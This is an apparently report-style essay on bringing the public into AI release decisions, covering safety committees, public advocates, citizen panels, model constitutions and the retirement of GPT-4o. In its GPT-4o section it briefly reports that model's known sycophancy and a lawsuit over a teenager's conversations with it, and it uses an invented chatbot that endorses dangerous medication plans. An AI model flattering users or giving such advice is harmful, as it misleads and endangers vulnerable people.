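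The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Neither member represents patients, consumers or workers.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. When Anthropic described the trust, it acknowledged that this status makes directors directly accountable only to shareholders. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike the balance. If the invented epilepsy chatbot belonged to such a company, the chatbot's victims could sue over their injuries but could not use that law to challenge the decision to release it.

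OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power because it can halt the release of a model. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance. He also testified that its requests for more data had delayed other models.

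Kolter heads a university department of machine learning. Fortune (2024) listed the committee's other members as the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher. The committee therefore has technical knowledge but no one whose job is to speak for users. Its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. If it has none, the members probably depend on the company to tell them what to ask about.

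Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain adds that two of those nine, both appointed in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

The public's best link to these decisions is the attorneys general of California and Delaware, both of whom are elected. Fortune (2025) reported that they required OpenAI to put safety ahead of financial considerations as a condition of its 2025 restructuring. Voters authorize them to act and can hold them accountable, and they have a legal duty to protect the purposes of charities. But they act from outside the company, usually after a decision has been made, and answer only to voters in their own states.

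### Four ways to add the public

Lawmakers who wanted to bring affected people into these bodies could choose among four designs, or combine them.

| Design | Ground for representing people | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay seats, for people with no professional stake | Resemblance | They ask questions that experts no longer ask | They depend on others for evidence |
| Seats for civil-society groups | Authorization and accountability, if the group has active members | Groups have staff and gather many people's complaints | Unorganized people have no group |
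| Worker representatives | Election by workers | They know how a system behaves on the job | Their interests differ from users' |
| A funded public advocate | Legal duty | A permanent office can hire experts and follow a case for months | Those it represents can't usually dismiss it |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long included members of the public on the outside committees it often consults about whether to approve a drug. Most committee members are medical and statistical experts, but many committees include a consumer representative and some include a patient. Both can generally vote, but the industry representative can't.

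*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared the FDA's decisions with its committees' votes from 2010 to 2021. The agency approved new drugs after 97% of favorable votes but withheld approval after only 67% of unfavorable ones, so an unfavorable vote often didn't prevent approval. The comparison can't show how much the committees influenced the agency, because both read the same evidence and might have agreed anyway.

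The study doesn't isolate the votes of consumers and patients either. An older study, Lurie and colleagues' *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (2006), suggests that a few seats rarely decide the result. It recalculated the votes on particular drugs without the members who had financial conflicts. In most meetings the margin became less favorable to the drug, but the majority never changed sides. One or two public members would probably have had no more effect on the count, though they could have influenced the discussion.

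American research ethics boards give lay people a different kind of power. At a full meeting, a board can't review a study unless a member whose main concerns are nonscientific is present, although the scientists can outvote that person. An AI release board could easily adopt the same rule.

Evidence on worker representatives is better, although it concerns wages and investment rather than safety. In 1994 Germany stopped requiring newly founded stock corporations below a certain size to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while older firms kept the requirement. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared firms founded just before and after the change. Firms with worker seats invested more, contrary to opponents' fears that the seats would drive investors away, but the seats had little or no effect on wages.

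With AI, it matters which workers hold the seats. An engineer at the developer might know about the tester's warning before the epilepsy update, but she may also own shares that gain value when the company releases on time. Nurses who care for patients following the chatbot's advice see the consequences and own no shares. A board would need seats for both engineers and nurses to have both kinds of knowledge.

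### What utility advocates have achieved

A public advocate is a funded office or group with a right to take part in proceedings on the public's behalf. Many American states have a consumer advocate that does this in electricity cases and can appeal the regulator's decision.

Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller compared states with and without consumer advocates in *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (2014). Regulators tended to allow utilities lower profits where an advocate took part. This is evidence that advocates affect outcomes, which the studies of FDA committees lack. But states did not create advocates at random, and a state that creates one may also appoint tougher regulators. A lower allowed profit is also an imperfect measure of success, since a utility that earns too little may neglect its power lines.

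Florida's consumer advocate often negotiates directly with utilities. Littlechild (2009), in *Stipulated Settlements, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida*, found that the advocate's settlements accounted for about three-quarters of the value of the rate reductions he studied, nearly $4 billion over 25 years. The study has no comparison group, so some of those reductions might have happened anyway. But it shows that companies will bargain with an opponent who can contest their case before a regulator.

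The utility advocate model is harder to apply to AI. Most households want lower bills, so an electricity advocate usually knows which side to take, but chatbot users disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be. Utilities also need permission to raise prices, which gives the advocate a proceeding to join, while most AI developers can release an update without it. A law that created a public advocate on AI would also have to create a proceeding, or at least let the advocate start one.

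### Two votes, or a right to an answer

Suppose the company behind the epilepsy chatbot has a release board of 12, including two public members, and a release needs seven votes. Suppose also that the public members always vote together. If five or six of the other ten members favor the release, the public members' votes decide the result. If seven or more do, the release goes ahead however the public members vote.

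If each of the other ten were equally likely to vote either way, and they voted independently, the chance of a five-five or six-four split in favor would be

(252 + 210) / 1,024 ≈ 45%

The two votes matter less often when the other ten members expect to approve, as members of a release board usually do. If each of the ten has an 80% chance of voting yes, the two votes matter about 11% of the time. At 90%, they matter about 1% of the time. In practice the figure could be lower still, because colleagues who have read the same safety case tend to agree.

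In the invented example, the safety case left out the March 9 test, in which the new version endorsed 22 of 400 dangerous plans, compared with 4 for the old version. Without those results, the public members would have had no reason to object, so the vote might well have been 12 to 0.

Suppose instead that any two members can require evidence and a written answer before a release. On March 12, the public members ask for every test of medical advice that staff have run on the new version, required or not, and a written explanation of why the results don't justify a delay. The company has to produce the March 9 results. If those results persuade each of the other ten members to vote no with 50% probability, and the public members also vote no, the release's chance of getting seven votes falls to about 17%.

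The board could still approve the update, but it would then have a dated document explaining why it had accepted a fivefold increase in dangerous replies, which a regulator or court could later request. Executives who know this may read the results more carefully.

Giving the power to any two members is better than reserving it for the public members. An executive with doubts could then use it with one public member, and the company would gain less by appointing two people who never ask questions. Germany's constitution similarly lets a quarter of the members of parliament force an inquiry that the majority doesn't want.

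The obvious risk is delay. If the two members could make one request for each major release, and a company that releases every 110 days had a week to answer, they could hold it up for about 6% of the time, which seems a modest delay. Corrections to dangerous faults should be exempt, since otherwise the two members could keep a faulty version in use while they waited for a reply. The rule would also need a penalty for false or incomplete answers.

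Its main limitation is that members have to know what to request. A small staff and a standing demand for a list of all tests would help. The members would also need access to confidential results, on terms like those for an accused company's outside advisers.

### Capture, tokenism, money and rival claims

Companies can win over the people who are supposed to challenge them. In *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (2017), McCoy and colleagues examined 104 of the largest American patient groups and found that at least 83% took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. AI developers could easily fund patients' groups too. Developers may also shape oversight before it begins. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) criticized a proposal for a group of executives and officials to develop ways of vetting models, because the companies under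 review would help design the review.

Lawmakers can require representatives to disclose their funding, bar them from taking developers' money and limit their terms. These rules guard against direct payments better than against the influence of sympathy, ambition or a shared professional background. Public funding makes representatives dependent on legislators instead. In 2011, for example, Ohio's legislature sharply cut the budget of the state's utility consumer advocate and stopped it from running a call center for complaints.

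Even independent members may have no effect on a regulator's decision. In November 2020, none of the voting members of an FDA committee accepted the main trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as primary evidence that it worked. The agency approved the drug the following June through a faster route, based on its effect on brain plaques. ECNL worries that the Commission could similarly treat the Advisory Forum as a "box-ticking" exercise.

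A duty to publish reasons for rejecting advice makes the advice harder to ignore, and a right to evidence lets members do more than vote. But a company with good lawyers can write a polite answer and continue as before. The duty to publish reasons works best when someone else, such as a regulator or a judge, can reject an inadequate answer.

Representatives also need money. A developer can assign a dozen engineers to defend an update, while a patients' association may have one policy officer covering every subject it works on. The Brussels Times' *EU launches civil society forum amid fears of shrinking democratic freedoms* quotes the Commission's Henna Virkkunen as saying that civil society groups too often face "financial strain".

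A levy on developers could pay for an advocate without letting any of them choose who it is. A levy of 0.01% on a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would raise $5 million, enough for a small office and some outside experts. California also makes utilities reimburse groups that contribute substantially to a regulatory decision. This lets several groups take part, but they must first pay the costs themselves, which excludes the poorest. No levy would let an advocate match a frontier developer's spending, so the advocate would have to choose which cases to take on.

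Rival groups may all claim to speak for the same people. Before the aducanumab decision, the Alzheimer's Association urged approval while the consumer group Public Citizen opposed it. Michael Saward argues in *The Representative Claim* (2010) that speaking for others is always a claim, which the people concerned may accept or reject. An epilepsy association might reasonably want chatbots to refuse all questions about stopping medicine, while patients who can't afford a doctor might reasonably want careful answers.

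A regulator can hear several groups rather than treat one as the true representative, and it can ask each how many members it has, who funds it and how it reached its position. The law can require an advocate to report disagreements among patients instead of combining their views into one. These measures still leave out people who belong to no group, such as a woman who distrusts doctors and consults a chatbot on her own. A panel chosen by lot might reach some of them.

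### People abroad

Many of the people a frontier model affects live outside the country where its developer is based. A patient in Kenya can't vote for California's attorney general, and her country's market may be too small for her own government to bargain with an American company. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 in June 2026, those users had no say in the decision.

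The UN's scientific panel comes closest to including the public. The United Nations says its members reflect different regions, genders and levels of technological development. IISD, a policy institute, lists nominees from countries including Nigeria, Pakistan, Senegal, Uganda and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the Assembly appointed the members in a vote, so governments took part in choosing them.

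The United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* states that the panel's members serve in a personal capacity, so a Senegalese member does not represent Senegal. The panel assesses research and can't demand a company's records or order a correction.

Some democratic theorists hold that everyone a decision affects should have a part in making it. Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this principle, taken strictly, would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything, because almost any decision might affect almost anyone. A regulator deciding a case about a chatbot could not apply the principle that strictly.

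Rights short of a vote are more practical. A law could let foreign patients' groups and regulators submit evidence, require a response to it, and instruct the public advocate to count injuries abroad. This would also help at home, because two unusual relapses in Nairobi and three in Boston might together reveal a fault that would go unnoticed in either city alone. Developers could reasonably ask for limits, such as allowing submissions only about countries where they offer the product.

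Such rights depend on the country that grants them. An American agency could read a Kenyan doctor's evidence, reply to it and still give priority to American users or to competition with China. The European Union has leverage because companies want access to its market. Smaller countries would have to act together, for example by appointing a joint advocate and approving a product only if the developer answers the advocate's questions. A company might respond by withdrawing from all of them, and people there would lose the product's good advice as well as its bad advice.

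## Consulting the public on releases, updates and retirements

Patients' associations and public advocates represent people who have organized or whom a law has named. To hear from everyone else, a company or regulator has to ask them. Several have consulted the public since 2023, mostly about how AI should behave in general. None of the consultations described below let the public decide on a particular release, update or retirement.

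### Four ways to ask

| Method | Who takes part | What they learn first | How organizers combine views | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open comment | Anyone who hears about it and has time | What the notice tells them | Staff read and summarize the comments | The agency, in American federal rulemaking; nobody, if a company asks |
| Survey | A sample that matches the population | Usually nothing | Weighted percentages | Nobody |
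| Online opinion mapping | A recruited sample or volunteers | A short introduction | Software finds statements that different groups support | Nobody, unless the organizer promises to |
| Mini-public | Dozens or hundreds of people, usually drawn by lot | Briefing papers and answers from experts | Discussion, then a vote or a repeated survey | The body that commissioned it, if it promised to |

In an open comment process, an authority publishes a proposal or a list of questions, sets a deadline, reads the replies and decides. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, did this for its rules on AI in healthcare. MHRA (2026) reports that 760 people and institutions replied, while partner organizations held discussions with the public and sought out groups that seldom take part. Without such outreach, the people who reply are mostly those with strong views or a paid policy officer. Campaigns can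 also overwhelm the process with comments. When American regulators took comments on internet rules in 2017, nearly 18 million of the 22 million they received were fake, according to New York's attorney general.

Surveys reach people who would never write in. In late 2025 the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans for Anthropic, including people who don't use AI. It set quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity in each state, then weighted the answers to match the census. Anthropic (2026) reports that 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts. But people answer surveys from what they already know, and few have considered how many needless hospital visits are acceptable to catch one emergency.

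A mini-public gives people time to think about such a question. It is a group of people, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue and give a judgment. Organizers typically:

1. send invitations to thousands of random addresses;
2. draw members from those who volunteer, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and other traits;
3. hand out briefing papers that people with different views have checked;
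4. let members question experts and talk in small groups;
5. collect recommendations by vote, or repeat a survey that members answered at the start.

Online opinion mapping is quicker. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Software then groups people who vote alike, and organizers look for statements that every group supports.

### Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution

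In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used opinion mapping to write a constitution, a list of principles for training a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

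The researchers started with 21 example statements. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own, and they contributed 1,127. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything a constitution could not put into effect, which left 275. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. The participant who wrote it may have wanted Anthropic to give the model a way to do so, but the exercise covered only how the model should behave.

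The software found two groups of voters. To choose statements, the researchers multiplied the estimated shares of each group that agreed:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Statements needed a score of at least 0.723 to be included, a cutoff that gave the public's constitution as many distinct ideas (95) as Anthropic's own. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and is included, while one with 100% support in group A and 60% in group B scores 0.60 and is rejected. If group A is twice as large as group B, about 87% of all participants support the rejected statement, slightly more than the 86% who support the included one.

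*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The formula gives a sizable minority something like a veto only if its members vote alike often enough for the software to group them together. People with epilepsy probably disagree with one another about most principles for chatbots, so the software would scatter them across both groups and the formula would not protect them.

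Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The constitutions shared roughly half their ideas, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. But the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Those conflicts are the hard part of medical advice, since nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be both helpful and careful.

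The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, for which Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, objects that the new document doesn't mention the public experiment and uses none of its lessons. The omission is clear, but the second claim is harder to prove, because a long document could share ideas with the public's list without having taken them from it.

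### OpenAI asks people to rank replies

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries compared model replies instead of reading the Model Spec. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree, ranked four replies to each, and explained the ranking. Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

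A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This is probably weaker evidence of public approval of the Spec than it seems, because the model had already learned from human preference data and may have applied the Spec in a way that people tend to like.

Researchers and a second automated process turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes one change the company adopted, which clarified that the rules on political content for a broad audience apply regardless of politician or party. Many participants favored a proposal for more tailored political content, but OpenAI rejected it because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share of participants also supported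 allowing erotica for adults, which OpenAI put off until it had better safeguards.

Both refusals are defensible. OpenAI pointed out that participants had judged single replies without considering wider effects such as mass persuasion, but the company had designed the exercise that way. It could have explained the risk to the same participants and asked them again. It acknowledged that it had not checked its final proposals with them either.

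### Meta's forums and the citizens' assemblies

Meta has run Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab since 2022. Participants read briefing material, talk online in groups of 8 to 10 with an AI moderator, question experts, and answer the same survey before and after. The October 2023 forum asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States what principles should guide chatbots.

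According to NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*, the share of the 393 American participants who saw AI's impact as positive rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, a net gain of about 18 people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) also surveyed a control group that did not deliberate, which helps separate the forum's effect from the effect of news events.

A control group can show that a forum changed opinions, but showing that it changed a decision requires knowing what the company would otherwise have done. Six months after the forum, Broxmeyer (2024) wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta's teams were reviewing the findings. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta later credited the forum with shaping what its chatbots remember, how they notify users and how neutral they are by default.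 Participants had overwhelmingly accepted that chatbots could draw on past conversations if users knew about it. Meta had good commercial reasons to want that anyway, so the chatbots' use of memory is weak evidence of the forum's influence. Meta makes a more specific claim about an earlier forum on bullying in virtual worlds, which it says played a direct role in its decision to offer creators an automatic speech detection tool.

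In November 2025, Meta and five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, held a forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and civil society groups vetted the briefing material. Participants were wary of agents doing high-risk medical or financial work, but were more open to it if users had to approve the final step. This is directly relevant to the epilepsy chatbot, which gave a patient a complete schedule with no doctor involved. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports these findings but names no decision that followed from them.

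Citizens' assemblies, which are mini-publics that usually advise governments, have also begun to discuss AI. The AI center at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, held one for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The center recruited 40 members from 7,000 random addresses and published their 20 proposals in February 2026. A university can't require governments or developers to respond to the proposals. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions in October 2025.

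The European Commission held a larger panel on democracy in 2026, with AI as one of several topics. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 people drawn by lot from all 27 member states delivered 23 recommendations after three months. Ireland may go further, since a parliamentary committee recommended in June that it hold a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

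| Consultation | Change in participants' opinions | Change in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Public constitution, 2023 | Not measured | One principle added to Claude 3 |
| Meta's chatbot forum, 2023 | Americans slightly more positive about AI | Meta credits it with influence on memory, notices and defaults |
| OpenAI's ranking exercise, 2025 | Not measured | Some wording clarified; two popular proposals refused or put off |
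| Forum on AI agents, 2025 | More open to risky uses if users keep control | None named |
| Swiss assembly, 2025–26 | No published before-and-after comparison | No body obliged to act |
| European panel, 2026 | No published before-and-after comparison | The Commission says it will inform its work on democracy |

OpenAI's exercise produced the most traceable result, because the company published what it refused as well as what it accepted.

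### Who is missing from a panel of 40

If organizers choose n people at random, and a group makes up a share p of the population, the chance that the panel includes nobody from the group is

(1 − p)^n

For a group that is 5% of the population, a panel of 40 has a 0.95^40 ≈ 13% chance of including nobody. For a panel of 100 the chance is about 0.6%. Smaller groups do much worse. About 1% of Americans have active epilepsy, so a panel of 40 would leave them out 67% of the time and a panel of 100 would do so 37% of the time. To be 95% sure of including at least one, organizers would need about 300 people. (The 3/n rule for clean tests of a chatbot gives the same answer.)

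Real panels are also less random than the formula assumes, because most people ignore their invitations. Those who accept tend to have more free time and interest in the subject. Organizers correct for this with quotas, which reserve places for people with certain traits. A panel of 40 might reserve two places for a group that is 5% of the population, which removes the 13% risk.

Quotas work only for traits that organizers record. Huang and colleagues could not balance their sample by race because the survey company's tools did not track it. Each extra quota also makes the panel harder to fill, and a group that makes up 1% of the population would get less than half a seat on a proportional panel of 40. A quota also doesn't ensure that the person who fills the seat is typical of the group. Someone with epilepsy who gives up three weekends to discuss AI may be much more comfortable with chatbots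 than most people with epilepsy.

Even a member chosen at random can't represent a group whose members disagree. Suppose 60% of people with epilepsy want chatbots to answer questions about stopping medicine, with warnings, and 40% want them to refuse. One patient chosen at random has a 40% chance of holding the minority view. With five patients, there is still a 32% chance that most of them hold it, and with 25 the chance is 15%.

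One patient can still tell the panel something nobody else there knows, for instance that people ask a chatbot because their next appointment is four months away. The panel can use that reason without knowing how many patients share it. To find that out, a regulator should survey several hundred patients. It could also convene a separate patients' group and publish its conclusions next to the main panel's, so that the 39 other panel members can't outvote patients on a question about their own medicine.

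### The two retirements of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. VentureBeat reports that users organized under the hashtag #Keep4o and argued that the older model's tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency made it uniquely valuable. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would retire the model again, and it did so 15 days later.

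OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The percentage makes the group sound smaller than it was. Even if ChatGPT had only the 500 million users OpenAI reported in spring 2025, 0.1% would be 500,000 people. OpenAI's count may also include users with free accounts, who made up most of ChatGPT's users and could not choose GPT-4o.

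In their statement, #keep4o (2026), protesters accused OpenAI of breaking public promises about how long GPT-4o would stay available and how much notice users would get. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had begun making their own replacements.

Other people had reason to want the model gone. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that it was known for sycophancy, and that OpenAI had already had to reverse one update that made this much worse. In August 2025, the month of the first retirement, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o. The parents of the woman with epilepsy sued in 2026. The model affected these parents whether or not they had used it.

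OpenAI did not give safety as a reason for retiring GPT-4o. Its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the model stayed available to software developers, which suggests the company did not think it was too dangerous to use.

The method of consultation could have decided the answer. Open comment would have drawn thousands of devoted users and very few bereaved parents. A random survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users would have included, on average, one person who chose GPT-4o that day. A panel drawn from the whole population would have included many parents and probably nobody who stood to lose the model.

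Users' attachment to GPT-4o is also ambiguous evidence. Many people will want to keep a model that flatters them, so their attachment may be partly a result of the flattery. But some used GPT-4o for writing or for company during an illness, and it would be condescending to assume they were all mistaken about what helped them.

Whether to retire a model is a separate question from how to retire it. If good evidence shows that a model seriously harms people, it should be retired even if many users are satisfied with it, because the people harmed never agreed to be harmed for other users' benefit. Attached users know most about how to retire a model: how much notice they need, which features have no substitute, and who might be in distress on the day. Where the evidence of harm is weak, their wishes should also count toward keeping the model. OpenAI attributed its decision to usage and better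 replacements and cited no urgent danger. On that account, 15 days' notice was needlessly short.

### Consulting about a product that keeps changing

Belgium's 2024 citizens' panel on AI met over three weekends, according to Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, and the European panel took three months. Major frontier releases arrive about every 110 days, with many smaller updates between them. A new panel for each update would not finish before the next one shipped, so most consultation has to happen before an update exists.

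A standing panel would save time on recruitment and basic teaching. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a proposal for a permanent one in Britain. A panel of 100 might replace a quarter of its members every three months, so each serves for a year. Longer terms would give members more knowledge but also more time to start thinking like the developers they meet. Repeated online consultations can add people from other countries. The Collective Intelligence Project reached 1,103 people in 69 countries in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, though it warns that this was not a representative poll.

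The panel's main job would be to set limits in advance, so that testers can apply one value judgment to many updates. Suppose the panel hears from doctors, patients and people who have paid for needless emergency visits, and decides that a chatbot may cause up to 20 needless visits for each extra emergency it catches. If an update catches 30 more emergencies in a million conversations and causes 450 more needless visits, the ratio is 15, so the company can release it without asking the panel. If the update causes 900 more needless visits, the ratio is 30 and the panel must review it.

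Whether a change is major should depend on its effects. None of the three changes that degraded Claude Code in 2026 altered the model's weights, so a rule that covered only new weights would have missed them all.

| Change | Consultation |
|---|---|
| Bug fix, security patch or return to an earlier version | None, but the company lists it publicly |
| Update that stays within every agreed limit | None; the regulator checks a sample of the test results |
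| Update that breaks a limit | Panel review before release |
| New kind of use, such as a health product, a companion for teenagers or an agent that spends money | Panel review before release |
| Removal of a safeguard or of users' control over their data | Panel review before release |
| Retirement of a version that many people depend on | Panel review, with a separate group of its users, before the notice period starts |
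| Emergency correction | Act first; panel review within 30 days |

Testers should compare each update with both the previous version and the last version the panel reviewed. If eight updates in a row each raise the rate of dangerous medical replies by 10%, none of them looks major, but together they more than double the rate (1.1^8 ≈ 2.1).

The company can classify its own updates at first, because it knows them best, as long as the regulator can overrule it and fine it for hiding a major change. Companies will design updates to fall just inside the limits, which is acceptable if the limits are right and the regulator keeps some of its test questions secret.

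In an emergency, the developer of the epilepsy chatbot would add its filter or restore the old version the same day, without consulting anyone. The panel would then review what the filter had blocked. It might keep the filter, narrow it or recommend removing it. The measure would lapse after a fixed period unless the regulator renewed it and gave reasons. Without an end date, a company could call an unpopular change an emergency and never hold the review.

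### Whether a published answer is enough

Consultation can make a decision look democratic even if it was already made. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) studied the European Union's citizens' panels on virtual worlds and AI. They found that the results largely matched what the EU was already doing, such as investing in new technology and forming partnerships with business. They argue that the panels' design steered members toward the interests of governments and companies.

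Agreement with existing policy doesn't prove that the members were steered, since they may have liked the policy. Control of the questions is better evidence, and in every trial described here the organizers or sponsors chose the subject. Participants could tell Anthropic how a chatbot should behave but not whether to release it. Some supporters of consultation also expect it to help sales. Rose (2026) argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that public input would align AI with society's expectations, ease anxiety and boost adoption. A company that mainly wants adoption has little reason to ask the public whether it should release a product, because the answer might be no.

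The usual remedy is to require a published response with reasons. The record so far suggests this does some good. OpenAI's response let outsiders see that it had refused two popular ideas and judge its reasons. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta promised after its 2024 forum to disclose more about how it used the results, and the lab promised calls with past participants to report back. Meta has published pages on the effects of its forums, but they describe influence in general terms and don't list the recommendations it rejected.

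A company that writes its response after a consultation can also credit the public with a decision it had already made. To prevent this, the company could deposit its plan with the regulator before the consultation starts. It would then have to answer each recommendation by a deadline and say whether the plan had changed. If the public disagreed with the company's plans in six of ten consultations and the company never changed any of them, that would be strong evidence that the consultations made no difference, however well the company explained itself. If the public agreed all ten times, the regulator should look at who chose the questions.

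Even this would not force a company to ask about the decisions that matter most, so the panel would need the right to add some questions to the agenda. In the epilepsy chatbot case, a panel with that right might have asked in February whether the company tested medical advice before every update. A truthful answer would have revealed, a month before the release, that the medical test wasn't required.
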